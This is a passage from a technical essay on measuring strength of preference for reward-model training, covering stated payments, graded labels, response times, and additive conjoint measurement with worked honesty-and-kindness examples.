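(a, d), (b, d), (a, c), (a, b), (b, c), (c, d).

Here (a, b) is larger than (c, d), but (a, c) is smaller than (b, d). The same clash ruled out a strong utility for the earlier table of win rates. It occurs even though nothing here looks unreasonable and longer steps are always larger than the shorter ones they contain.

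Gerasimou's alternative gives a number s(a, b) to each pair instead of a score to each option. Larger steps get larger numbers, reversing a step changes its sign, and if a is better than b and b than c, then s(a, c) is at least as large as both s(a, b) and s(b, c). For a finite set of options, such numbers exist if the ordering of steps is complete and transitive, if reversing two steps reverses their order, and if a is at least as good as b whenever (a, c) is at least as large as (b, c). The numbers are only ordinal, so they can't show that one preference is twice as strong as another. A reward model can't represent the example because it calculates every gap by subtracting one answer's score from another's. Only a model that takes both answers together as input could represent it.

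### What people say they would pay

Payments can measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) had labellers pick the better of two answers and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five labellers provided over 25,000 judgements on pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. In one pair, an explanation of common data structures was valued at 6.34 more than an answer that read only "#NAME?". In another, a slightly more formal account of the term "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13 more than the alternative. The labellers said pricing added roughly 6–10% to the time each pair took.

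Treating these prices as strengths of preference assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent, so one $5 improvement is worth exactly five $1 improvements. To make labellers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's values by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how people use money, but also any real difference in how much they care about the answers.

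To check the labels, they trained one model on the choices using DPO, and another on the payments using a variant of DPO that pushes each gap in score towards the stated payment. On held-out pairs, the second model's squared error in predicting payments was 56% lower. The payments therefore contain information that the first model did not recover from the choices. This doesn't show that the payments measure strength of preference, because the test used the same kind of label as the training. If labellers simply paid more for longer answers, a model that learned this pattern would also predict payments better.

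The labellers stated prices but did not actually pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite a frequent finding in experimental economics that stated and real payments do not differ much. Overstating every price by the same factor would not matter, since the unit is arbitrary, but people might exaggerate more for improvements that sound important, such as safety. For some of the labels, labellers rated improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money. On a small set that several people labelled, agreement was about 67%.

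In a better test, Whitfill and Slocum compared the labels with a different judgement, which of two systems the labeller preferred overall. The systems in each pair differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could make this judgement. Training on payments picked a system the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. Both methods count as right when the labeller is indifferent. This is the most direct evidence that the payments carry useful information about trade-offs. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the figures may exaggerate the advantage.

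They also trained a full language model on the real labels and checked how often it favoured the preferred answer.

| Held-out pairs | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
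| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

One would expect this pattern if payments direct training towards larger improvements. But most of these figures are close to 50%, and they depend heavily on the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty a tenth as large, the payment-weighted figures were 47% for choices and 76% for payments. With a penalty 2.5 times as large, they were 23% and 28%. On Arena-Hard, which compares a system with GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

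In a simulation where another reward model supplied the true gaps, training on the exact gaps raised the average true reward 50% more than training on the choices did. This estimates the benefit of perfect strength labels, but people's prices are far from perfect. Whitfill and Slocum suggest inferring strengths from choices between lotteries as future work, which would raise the question of attitude to risk again.

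### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Graded labels are easier to collect than prices, but developers often don't make full use of them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that labellers for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". For training, Meta merged the top two grades and discarded the rest.

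Their own method turns each grade into a number between 0 and 1. They suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, and using 0.75 as the label. The key assumption is that labels are right on average, so if 80% of people prefer the first answer, its labels must average 0.8. In their experiments, five grades instead of two raised accuracy on a separate benchmark from 76.7% to 81.0% for a small Llama model, and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a small Gemma model. Accuracy on data like the training data hardly changed. A reward model supplied all the labels in a way that made the key assumption true, so the experiments didn't test whether people would use the grades correctly.

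Even if labellers followed the instructions, these grades would measure agreement rather than strength. Nearly everyone prefers the answer without a typo, so a labeller who followed the instructions would give it the top grade even if the preference is weak. Under the assumption, graded and binary labels have the same expected loss, so they lead to the same scores with unlimited data, and the grades only reduce noise.

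*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption about grades. It sorts an annotator's comparisons by a signal of strength, then trains the reward model so that the gaps between its scores follow the same order. Because it compares signals only within groups, such as one annotator's labels, it doesn't matter if some people say "clearly better" more readily than others. *ResponseRank* tests this on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators and four labels per pair. Using the stated grades, "slight" or "clear", improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points over a Bradley–Terry model, which could easily be chance. Using the number of annotators who agreed on each pair improved accuracy by 3.0 points. But agreement is a rough choice frequency, so this gain too may reflect how obvious a difference is more than how much it matters.

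### How long people take to choose

People usually decide faster when the options are further apart in value. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) cites many laboratory studies of this effect and some from outside the laboratory. Journal editors, for example, take longer to decide on papers of borderline quality. Response times could therefore reveal strength of preference without an extra question.

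Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, first use response times to solve a problem with the ranking itself. Suppose a person's valuation fluctuates, so that x seems better than y by 1 unit on 70% of occasions and y seems better than x by 4 units on the other 30%. The person chooses x 70% of the time, but y is better by 0.5 units on average. Without some assumption about the noise, a majority of choices doesn't show which option has the higher average utility.

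Response times can rule such cases out. If larger differences produce faster choices, the choices of y in this example will be quick and the choices of x slow. The theorem says that x has at least as high an average utility if, for every time t,

(1 − p) × F_y(t) ≤ p × F_x(t)

where p is the probability of choosing x, and F_x(t) and F_y(t) are the shares of the choices of x and of y made by time t. In other words, at no point on the clock may choices of y outnumber choices of x. Suppose that in 100 trials the person chooses y 30 times, always after one second, and x 70 times, always after three. At two seconds y leads by 30 to 0, so the condition fails and we can't conclude that x is better.

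If the noise is symmetric, response times can also be used to rank gaps by size. Suppose z is better than x by m on average, and let p now be the probability of choosing z. The momentary difference falls below 0 with probability 1 − p and, by symmetry, exceeds 2m with the same probability. The person chooses z fastest when the difference exceeds 2m, and these choices make up a share (1 − p)/p of all choices of z. The time by which that share of z choices has been made therefore corresponds to a difference of 2m, and a longer time means a smaller gap.

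For instance, if z beats x 60% of the time, the relevant share is two thirds (40/60). If z beats y 80% of the time, it is one quarter (20/80). Suppose two thirds of the choices of z over x take less than 4 seconds, and a quarter of the choices of z over y take less than 2 seconds. The gap between z and y is then larger than the gap between z and x, so the person prefers x to y, even if nobody asked them to compare the two. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues stress that average or median times would not support this inference.

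This yields only an ordering of gaps, because the theorem doesn't specify how quickly response times fall as the difference grows. Benkert and colleagues show that an analyst who knew the exact relationship could recover the whole distribution of differences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes one, the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Evidence starts at 0 and drifts towards one answer at a rate equal to the difference in reward, with random jitter, and the person chooses when it reaches 1/2 or −1/2. The choice probabilities are then exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model, and the average time is

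(2P − 1) / (2 × difference in reward)

where P is the probability of choosing the better answer.

Under this model, response times can still show the strength of a preference when choices no longer do. It is nearly impossible to distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 20 using choices alone, since the worse answer almost never wins in either case. The average response times are 0.05 and 0.025 units, so doubling the difference halves the time. Real response times also include reading and clicking, which could hide such a small gap in time.

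### When slow answers mislead

A choice may be fast only because the difference was easy to see. A labeller can spot a misspelt word at a glance, but may need several minutes to check a dose. If an analyst treats slow choices as weak preferences, the typo will look more serious than the wrong dose. Long answers also take longer to read whatever their quality, and some people are slower than others at everything.

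*ResponseRank* can remove some of these effects by comparing times only within one annotator's labels, or among texts of similar length. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched the performance of a Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, real response times were not a useful signal. The researchers suggest this may be because annotators also had to grade the preference, rate separate qualities and justify their choices, which added time unrelated to the strength of their preference.

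The theorem of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also requires the distribution of response times for each pair, but a typical dataset has one label per pair. Many people answering the same question can supply that distribution, but it then describes the group's average preference. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) use response times this way to study group preferences in surveys and to measure response biases.

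### What plain comparisons do well

Binary comparisons became popular partly because people make fewer errors with them. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, each randomly assigning 100 people either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They converted the numbers into comparisons to see which method put more pairs in the wrong order. For distances between cities, people who compared were wrong 17% of the time and people who gave numbers 46%. For the areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. Comparing was faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. Two of the tasks had no right answer, so error there meant disagreement between people.

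A number still contains more information than a comparison, so scores can give better estimates when their error rate is not much higher. Shah and colleagues used answers from five people at a time to estimate the true quantities in three tasks. Comparisons gave clearly better estimates of distances (a squared error of 0.17 against 0.33) and somewhat better estimates of musical pitch. Scores gave slightly better estimates of the number of spelling mistakes, where the error rates were 40% for comparisons and 46% for scores.

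These results are evidence against asking people to rate single answers on a scale. They are weaker evidence against using payments, since people still compare two answers and need little extra time. A developer can also mix kinds of labels in one dataset. In *ResponseRank*, a comparison with no signal of strength contributes the same loss as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so a small set of comparisons with strength labels can be combined with a much larger set of plain ones.

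## Testing whether values add up: conjoint measurement

A plain ranking can measure more than order, even without gambles, payments or response times, if the options differ on two or more attributes and the person has to give up some of one to get more of another. The theory behind this, additive conjoint measurement, gives conditions under which an option's value is a sum of separate values for its attributes, and shows that a rich enough ranking then puts each attribute on an interval scale.

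Debreu published a version of the theory in 1960. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey gave an algebraic version in *Simultaneous conjoint measurement*. Their version doesn't require any way of laying preferences end to end, so it removed the British Association commission's main reason for ruling out measurement in psychology.

For two attributes, an additive representation consists of functions v and w such that a person ranks (a, p) at least as high as (b, q) exactly when

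v(a) + w(p) ≥ v(b) + w(q)

Here a and b are levels of the first attribute, and p and q are levels of the second.

The functions can be curved. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, describe someone who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but also prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. No fixed value per garment can explain both choices, but an additive representation can if, for example, three pairs of trousers are worth 4, six pairs 5 and three jackets 3. The simplest reward models take a weighted sum of features, so they make the stricter assumption that every extra unit of a feature adds the same value.

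### Using one attribute as a ruler for the other

Bouyssou and Pirlot's main example is a consultant choosing an office. Take just two attributes, the length of the commute and the share of clients who live nearby. One office has a 20-minute commute and 70% of clients nearby. If the commute were 25 minutes instead, what share of clients would make up for it? The consultant says 78%. We then ask the same question about an office with a 20-minute commute and 78% of clients nearby, and the answer is 88%. If value is additive, these answers mean that

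v(20 min) + w(70%) = v(25 min) + w(78%)
v(20 min) + w(78%) = v(25 min) + w(88%)

The eight-point step from 70% to 78% client access is therefore worth as much to the consultant as the ten-point step from 78% to 88%, because each exactly makes up for the same five minutes. We can score the three levels 0, 1 and 2, even though the consultant never had to say how strongly they preferred anything.

A standard sequence is a series of levels separated by equal steps in value. It measures value the way a row of identical rods measures length. We can now use the step from 70% to 78% to measure commutes. Suppose the consultant finds a 16-minute commute with 70% of clients exactly as good as a 20-minute commute with 78%. The step from 20 minutes to 16 is then also worth 1, and the totals are as follows.

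| | 70% of clients | 78% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 minutes | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The consultant has not yet compared the two offices that total 3. If value is additive, they must be equally good, so if the consultant clearly prefers one, no sum can describe all the consultant's preferences. *The Conjoint Measurement Problem* (Johnston, 1966) describes the same check for the loudness of tones, with one dial for intensity and another for frequency. If the two contributions add up, all the settings along each diagonal of such a table must sound equally loud.

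To measure more finely, we would start with a smaller step, such as one minute of commuting.

### The axioms

Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave what is now the usual list of axioms in their 1971 textbook, *Foundations of Measurement*. In terms of answers that differ in honesty and kindness, the main ones are:

- Weak order: the person's ranking of the combinations is complete and transitive.
- Independence, or single cancellation: if one level of honesty is better than another at some level of kindness, it is better at every level of kindness. The same holds with the attributes exchanged.
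- Double cancellation: for any honesty levels a, b, c and kindness levels p, q, r, if (b, p) is at least as good as (a, q), and (c, q) is at least as good as (b, r), then (c, p) is at least as good as (a, r).
- Solvability: if one level of kindness makes an answer better than some target and another makes it worse, a level in between makes it exactly as good.
- The Archimedean axiom: counting equal steps will eventually pass any given level.

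Double cancellation gets its name from what happens when we write its two premises as sums and add them:

v(b) + w(p) ≥ v(a) + w(q)
v(c) + w(q) ≥ v(b) + w(r)

v(b) and w(q) appear on both sides, so they cancel and leave v(c) + w(p) ≥ v(a) + w(r). The comparison between the two offices that total 3 tests a special case called the Thomsen condition, which replaces "at least as good" with "exactly as good". The 1971 list includes this condition instead of the full axiom.

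Every axiom on the list must hold for a sum to describe the ranking, except solvability, which can fail just because there are too few levels. The safety-first person who looks at helpfulness only to break ties violates the Archimedean axiom, for instance, because no number of steps in helpfulness makes up for even a small loss of safety.

Luce and Tukey's original list doesn't include independence, but their stronger version of solvability implies it when combined with double cancellation. Their version requires that any change in one attribute, however large, can be matched by some change in the other. Johnston considers this the major drawback of their system, since it applies only to attributes without upper or lower limits. The 1971 version requires a matching level only when there are available levels above and below it.

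### What the scale does and doesn't fix

If v and w fit the ranking and the axioms hold, any other pair of functions that fits must have the form

s × v + k and s × w + c

where s is positive and the same for both attributes. The two attributes therefore share a unit but have separate zeros. We can say that the improvement from 70% to 88% of clients is worth twice the improvement from 25 minutes to 20. We can't say that having 78% of clients nearby is worth more than having a 20-minute commute, because changing one of the zeros could reverse that.

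The result also depends on our decision to combine the attributes by adding. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking exponentials turns every sum into a product. If we rescore the steps 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 2 and 4 and multiply instead of adding, the totals of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the table become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which rank the offices in the same order. Under addition, every step improves an office by the same amount, while under multiplication each step improves it by twice as much as the one before. Choices between offices can't show which is right. Conjoint measurement therefore shows how much of one attribute makes up for a change in the other, but not whether the consultant cares as much about the difference between totals of 3 and 4 as about the difference between totals of 0 and 1. Finding that out requires evidence about strength of preference, such as direct comparisons of differences.

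### Nine answers that no sum can fit

Standard sequences require people to report when two options are equally good, which forced choices don't allow. But a ranking built from forced choices can still show that no sum of separate scores for each value fits a person's preferences. Suppose someone ranks nine answers to one prompt from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and the answers cover every combination of three levels of honesty and three levels of kindness.

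| | Low kindness | Medium kindness | High kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low honesty | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium honesty | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| High honesty | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so the ranking satisfies independence. A score also exists for it, since the ranks themselves are one. But three of the comparisons violate double cancellation:

- Medium honesty with low kindness (3) beats low honesty with medium kindness (2).
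- High honesty with medium kindness (8) beats medium honesty with high kindness (7).
- High honesty with low kindness (4) loses to low honesty with high kindness (5).

If value were a sum, the first comparison would mean that the first step up in honesty is worth more than the first step up in kindness. The second comparison would mean the same for the second steps. Together, the two steps in honesty would then be worth more than the two steps in kindness, but the third comparison shows the opposite.

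If we swap ranks 4 and 5, so that high honesty with low kindness beats low honesty with high kindness, a sum does fit the ranking. For example, we can score the levels of honesty 0, 12 and 19 and the levels of kindness 0, 8 and 14. But honesty scores of 0, 11 and 20 with kindness scores of 0, 10 and 12 produce the same ranking.

In both sets of scores, the first step in each attribute is larger than the second, as the ranking requires. Medium honesty with medium kindness (6) now ranks above high honesty with low kindness (5), so the first step in kindness is worth more than the second step in honesty. Together, the comparisons show that the largest step is the first in honesty, followed by the first in kindness, the second in honesty and the second in kindness.

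The ranking shows almost nothing about how much larger one step is than another. The first step in honesty is 1.7 times as large as the second in the first set of scores and 1.2 times as large in the other. Honesty scores of 0, 1000 and 1010 with kindness scores of 0, 995 and 1004 also fit, and they make the ratio 100. Nine answers are too few to establish an interval scale, even when a sum describes them perfectly.

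### What finite data can test

Real datasets are finite, so they can't directly refute either solvability or the Archimedean axiom. If we can't find a level of kindness that exactly makes up for a loss of honesty, solvability may be false, or we may not have tried the right level. Similarly, if fifty steps in helpfulness haven't made up for a small loss of safety, the fifty-first still might.

Choices can directly refute double cancellation, but satisfying it isn't enough to show that values add up. Adding a fourth, very high level of kindness to the ranking that a sum did fit changes the ranks of the original nine answers but not their order.

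| | Low kindness | Medium kindness | High kindness | Very high kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low honesty | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Medium honesty | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| High honesty | 5 | 9 | 11 | 12 |

Every choice of three columns satisfies double cancellation, but no sum fits the table. As before, the first step in honesty must be larger than the first step in kindness (3 beats 2), which must be larger than the second step in honesty (6 beats 5). The second step in honesty must in turn be larger than the third step in kindness (11 beats 10), and the third step in kindness must be larger than the first step in honesty (8 beats 7). The first step in honesty would therefore have to be larger than itself, which is impossible.

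In 1964 Dana Scott proved that, for a finite set of options, some sum fits if and only if there is no list of comparisons in which each level appears equally often on the winning and losing sides. In such a list, any sum gives the winners and the losers the same total value, so the winners cannot all be worth more than the options they beat. In the example, low honesty appears once on each side, medium honesty twice, high honesty once and every level of kindness once. If ties are allowed, such a list creates a contradiction only if at least one of its comparisons is strict.

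These conditions also indirectly test solvability and the Archimedean axiom. If all the axioms held across the full range of honesty and kindness, no finite part of the ranking could break Scott's conditions. The twelve answers break them, so at least one axiom fails, although the answers don't show which.

The number of lists grows quickly with the number of options, so looking for the scores directly is easier. Mallows and Vanderbei do this in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?* with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution to a set of linear inequalities. Each level gets an unknown score between 0 and 1. Each option's total must exceed that of the option ranked just below it by at least ε, and the computer finds the largest ε that allows this. If that ε is positive, adding scores can reproduce the ranking. Otherwise, no set of scores can do so.

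They used this method to count how many rankings can be reproduced by giving each attribute level a value and adding the values. They counted only rankings that have no ties and satisfy independence, with the order of levels within each attribute known in advance.

| Levels of the two attributes | Rankings | Rankings that fit a sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 42 | 36 | 86% |
| 3 and 4 | 462 | 295 | 64% |
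| 3 and 5 | 6,006 | 2,583 | 43% |
| 4 and 4 | 24,024 | 6,660 | 28% |
| 3 and 6 | 87,516 | 23,580 | 27% |

A three-by-three test is therefore weak, because a ranking picked at random from the 42 would pass 86% of the time. Mallows and Vanderbei also prove that when one attribute has only two levels, every ranking that satisfies independence fits a sum. If a dataset records honesty only as "honest" or "dishonest", and one other attribute varies, no such ranking can count against additivity.

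Even when a sum fits, different sets of scores can imply different results for comparisons that nobody has made. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate this with five rods and a few observed comparisons, some between single rods and some between rods laid end to end. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit all the observations, and so do lengths of 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. The second and third rods together are as long as the first and fourth together under the first set of lengths, but longer under the second.

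*Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when a finite set of comparisons fixes the scores up to the choice of zero and unit. Ties are essential because, if no two options are tied and at least three levels across the attributes have scores that can vary independently, we can always change one of the scores slightly without reversing any comparison. The equal totals in the office table leave no such freedom. A dataset of forced choices records no ties, so it can't fix an interval scale in this way, however consistent the choices are.

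### Which comparisons test additivity

The nine answers form 36 pairs. In 18 of them, the answers differ in only one attribute, and in another nine, one answer is better on both. Once we know which levels are better, independence determines the result of all 27. In the remaining nine pairs, one answer is more honest and the other is kinder, and only these trade-offs can be used to test whether value is additive. With more levels, the share of pairs that are trade-offs rises towards one half.

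Collecting more comparisons won't show whether values add up if one answer in each pair is better on some attributes and worse on none. A developer would create such pairs by matching an answer with a version that corrects one fault, or a strong model's answers with those of a weak model that is worse in every respect. A weighted sum of the attributes would predict these choices perfectly, but so would a product, or a rule that puts honesty first and uses kindness only to break ties. Ge and colleagues' result about weights arises for the same reason.

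Trade-offs are also harder to judge. People may take longer over them, disagree more often or choose inconsistently, so a developer who filters out noisy pairs may remove the comparisons that could test additivity.

### Why a third attribute helps

With three or more attributes, double cancellation no longer has to be a separate axiom. Weak order, independence, solvability and the Archimedean axiom are enough, provided that at least three attributes matter to the person. But independence now has to hold for groups of attributes as well as for single ones. If the person prefers one combination of honesty and kindness to another when both answers are short, they must also prefer it when both are long.

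To see how this replaces double cancellation, suppose that a person finds

- medium honesty with low kindness exactly as good as low honesty with medium kindness, and
- high honesty with medium kindness exactly as good as medium honesty with high kindness.

Double cancellation says that high honesty with low kindness must then be exactly as good as low honesty with high kindness. To prove it from independence, find a long and a short version of an answer such that shortening it is worth as much as the step from low to medium honesty. Since that step is worth as much as the step from low to medium kindness, shortening is worth as much as that too. We can then move through four equally good answers:

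1. High honesty, low kindness, short.
2. High honesty, medium kindness, long.
3. Medium honesty, high kindness, long.
4. Low honesty, high kindness, short.

Moving from the first answer to the second trades brevity for kindness. Moving from the second to the third uses the second fact about the person's preferences, and moving from the third to the fourth trades honesty for brevity. Independence guarantees that each trade is still fair at the new level of the attribute it leaves unchanged. The first and last answers are both short, so independence also lets us ignore length when comparing them, and the result follows.

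The same division appears when the attributes are different people's interests. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) also assumes double cancellation when someone's preferences depend only on their own interests and one other person's. When the preferences depend on more people's interests, it uses a theorem by Debreu instead.

Values can satisfy independence for each single attribute and still not be additive. Suppose the value of an answer is honesty × kindness + brevity, with every score positive, so that more of each attribute is always better. An answer with honesty 2 and brevity 1 loses to one with honesty 1 and brevity 3 by 3 to 4 if both have kindness 1, but wins by 11 to 8 if both have kindness 5. These two comparisons rule out every additive representation, so a test with three attributes can require fewer comparisons than double cancellation does.

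### When the attributes interact

Independence often fails for ordinary reasons. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of meals described by a main course and a wine. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so which wine is better depends on the food. Someone who likes variety may prefer pizza today if they will have steak tomorrow, and steak today if they will have pizza tomorrow. With language models, a confident tone makes a correct answer more useful but a wrong answer more dangerous.

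According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many authors blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes. For example, we could replace "confident tone" with "confidence that matches accuracy", and more of the new attribute might be better at every level of accuracy. Redefining attributes is often sensible, but we then learn less about the person from finding that their values are additive. With enough freedom, we could define an attribute called "overall quality" that explains every choice.

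Sometimes the ranking is additive only within certain regions. Suppose a person scores honesty and kindness on a common scale, then gives three quarters of the weight to whichever score is lower. If kindness is 6, raising honesty from 2 to 4 improves the answer by 1.5, but if kindness is 1, the same change improves it by only 0.5. More honesty is always better, so independence holds, but no single sum fits the whole range. One sum fits the region where honesty is lower, and a different sum fits the region where kindness is lower.

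*Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015) gives axioms for a model of this kind, in which the weights depend on how the attributes rank against each other. The axioms include a weaker form of independence that rules out only reversals of strict preference. They also include a condition called triple cancellation, which roughly requires that when we compare two steps in kindness by measuring each against the same step in honesty, the result doesn't depend on which step in honesty we use. This condition has to hold only within certain regions of the set of options.

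### Tests on people's judgements

Loudness has been a popular test case for additivity because experimenters can vary the sound in each ear separately and ask which combination is louder. Even for this simple sensation with two obvious attributes, they have reached different conclusions. Gerd Gigerenzer and Gerhard Strube rejected double cancellation in 1983. Ragnar Steingrimsson and Luce tested the Thomsen condition instead in 2005 and found that it held.

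Other tests use preferences between statements of opinion. They rely on Clyde Coombs's theory of unfolding, in which statements lie along a line and people prefer whichever is closest to their own position. Someone to the left of the midpoint between statements A and D prefers A, and someone to the right prefers D. People's choices therefore reveal the order of the midpoints. The midpoint of A and D lies to the left of the midpoint of B and C exactly when the positions of A and D have a smaller sum than the positions of B and C, so the order of the midpoints is a ranking of these sums.

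Several studies with six statements found that the midpoints satisfied double cancellation. But with six statements, a random order of midpoints would satisfy it about 59% of the time. When Andrew Kyngdon and Ben Richards used eight statements in 2007, they found orders that satisfied independence but violated double cancellation. *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods* (Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke, 2016) notes that a standard statistical model, which assumes that the statements have numerical positions, fitted the same data well. The good fit therefore did not show that those positions satisfied the axioms for a sum.

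### Allowing for noise

The axioms describe error-free rankings, so noisy labels can violate them even when a person's values are additive. Suppose such a person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the better answer's value is higher by 0.4 in each of the two premises of double cancellation, it wins each comparison about 60% of the time. In the third comparison, the differences add up to 0.8, so the better answer wins 69% of the time. With one label per pair, the labels violate double cancellation in one direction or the other about 22% of the time.

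With many labels on each pair, we can ask whether the observed frequencies are further from the axioms than chance would explain. Ordinary tests don't work well for this because the axioms restrict only the order of the true probabilities. In 2001 George Karabatsos proposed a method for test scores, which Heene and colleagues describe. The data form a table with groups of people as rows, questions as columns and the share of correct answers in each cell. The method then goes through these steps:

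1. Start with a random table of probabilities that obeys the axioms.
2. Pick a cell and propose a new probability for it, within the limits that the neighbouring cells allow.
3. Accept or reject the proposal at random, favouring values that make the observed answers more likely.
4. Repeat this for every cell many times, and compare the resulting tables with the data.

If the observed shares lie far outside the range of the accepted tables, the data violate the axioms. The test of independence limits each cell using the cells directly above, below, left and right of it. The test of double cancellation also uses the diagonal cells that represent trade-offs. Large tables need many checks. A table with three rows and 30 columns contains 4,060 instances of double cancellation.

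Heene and colleagues report that studies using such methods have found violations in test data even where the Rasch model seemed to fit. From their own simulations, which used 900 datasets, they concluded that the method could detect when a test measures two abilities instead of one. They tested only independence there, because a second ability should already make some questions easier for one group and harder for another. If independence fails, there is no reason to test double cancellation.

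### Is it fair to assume that an attribute is a quantity?

Michell's criticism of psychology goes beyond the Rasch paradox. In a 2000 article, he called the theory of psychological testing a pathological science. He argued that its practitioners assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities, never seriously test that assumption, and then disguise their failure to test it. He cited conjoint measurement as evidence that they could have tested it, since additivity has consequences that data can contradict.

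In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) accept part of the charge. Classical test theory defines a person's true score as their average score over an infinite series of imaginary repetitions of the test. This average exists by definition, so no data could refute its existence. They also agree that psychologists often add up the answers to a questionnaire and call the total a measurement without justifying this.

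But they argue that the charge doesn't apply to models such as Rasch's, which researchers regularly reject when the models don't fit the data. A test of fit checks several assumptions at once, including that a single attribute explains the answers and that the curve has the right shape, so it can't test separately whether the attribute is a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that no scientific hypothesis can be tested in isolation. They also point out that the Rasch model is itself additive, since ability and difficulty contribute separately to the log-odds of a correct answer. They consider it a version of conjoint measurement that allows for error.

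Borsboom and Mellenbergh disagree with Michell most deeply about what a failed test would show. Suppose one question is harder than another for most people but easier for the most intelligent, perhaps because they overcomplicate the other. Additivity then fails, but intelligence may still be a real quantity, and both questions may still provide evidence about it. Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard double cancellation as a useful check on additive models, but not as part of the definition of measurement. They think Michell should agree because he, like them, believes that attributes exist independently of our scales.

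They are right that an attribute may still be a quantity when double cancellation fails. But their defence of ordinary tests of fit is weaker. Heene and colleagues cite a proof by Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti, which implies that for any such model with a continuous attribute, an equivalent model exists in which the attribute takes only separate values. So a good fit can't show that the attribute is continuous. Another reason to check the axioms directly is that tests have found violations in data the Rasch model seemed to fit. The dispute continues, partly because of its consequences for psychology. According to *Measurement Theory*, an online textbook chapter, Sijtsma observed in 2012 that taking Michell's position seriously would require major changes in the field.

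### Additivity in reward learning

Nobody seems to have published a test of double cancellation on reward-learning data, and most comparison datasets could not support one. A prompt with two answers gives only one comparison, but the test requires at least three, among answers that share exact levels of each attribute. Each comparison would also need repeated labels.

A developer could collect suitable data by writing 16 answers to one prompt, one for each combination of four levels of honesty and four of kindness, and having each person judge the trade-offs several times. It would be hard to make an answer kinder without also making it less honest, longer or vaguer. If answers meant to have the same level of honesty or kindness didn't, an apparent violation might come only from how the answers were written.

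Comparing the predictions of a reward model that adds up the attributes with those of one that lets them interact is easier than conjoint measurement, but it does not test whether the person's ranking is additive. Suppose the true rewards for a less kind and a kinder answer are 1 and 3 at low honesty, and 2 and 6 at high honesty. More kindness adds 2 at low honesty and 4 at high honesty, so the attributes interact. Each reward is the product of a number for honesty (1 or 2) and a number for kindness (1 or 3), so taking logarithms removes the interaction without changing the ranking. An interaction in a fitted reward model may therefore result from the logistic link rather than from a failure of additivity in the person's ranking.

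A neural reward model can represent interactions, so it doesn't need additivity to rank answers. Additivity matters when a developer trains separate scores for honesty and kindness and adds them, or reports that people care twice as much about one as the other. If the two attributes interact in a way that no rescaling can remove, there is no fixed exchange rate between them. How much honesty a person would give up for more kindness then depends on how honest and kind the answer already is, in a way that no sum of separate scores can describe.

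## From preferences about single answers to preferences about whole policies

Additivity matters across prompts as well as within a single answer. A labeller compares two answers to one prompt, but training adjusts a policy that answers every prompt. An adjustment that improves some answers often makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a language model with DPO. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher at the end of training than at the start.

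To judge whether such a trade is worthwhile, a developer has to know how much each prompt matters. Labels on single prompts don't show this, even if a policy's value is the sum of the values of its answers. People also want some things from a policy that no sum over prompts can express, such as treating similar users alike.

### How much each prompt counts

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences between whole models. A model, for this purpose, is a list of probabilities π(y|x), the chance of giving answer y to prompt x. They assume that the developer's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and prove that this is so exactly when some reward function r gives every model the value

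Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y)

and the developer prefers models with higher values. The proof borrows a theorem about choice under uncertainty, with prompts in place of possible states of the world. The reward r is fixed except that one can multiply all of it by the same positive number and add a separate constant for each prompt. Prompts therefore share a unit but have separate zeros, just as the commute and the share of nearby clients did in the choice of an office.

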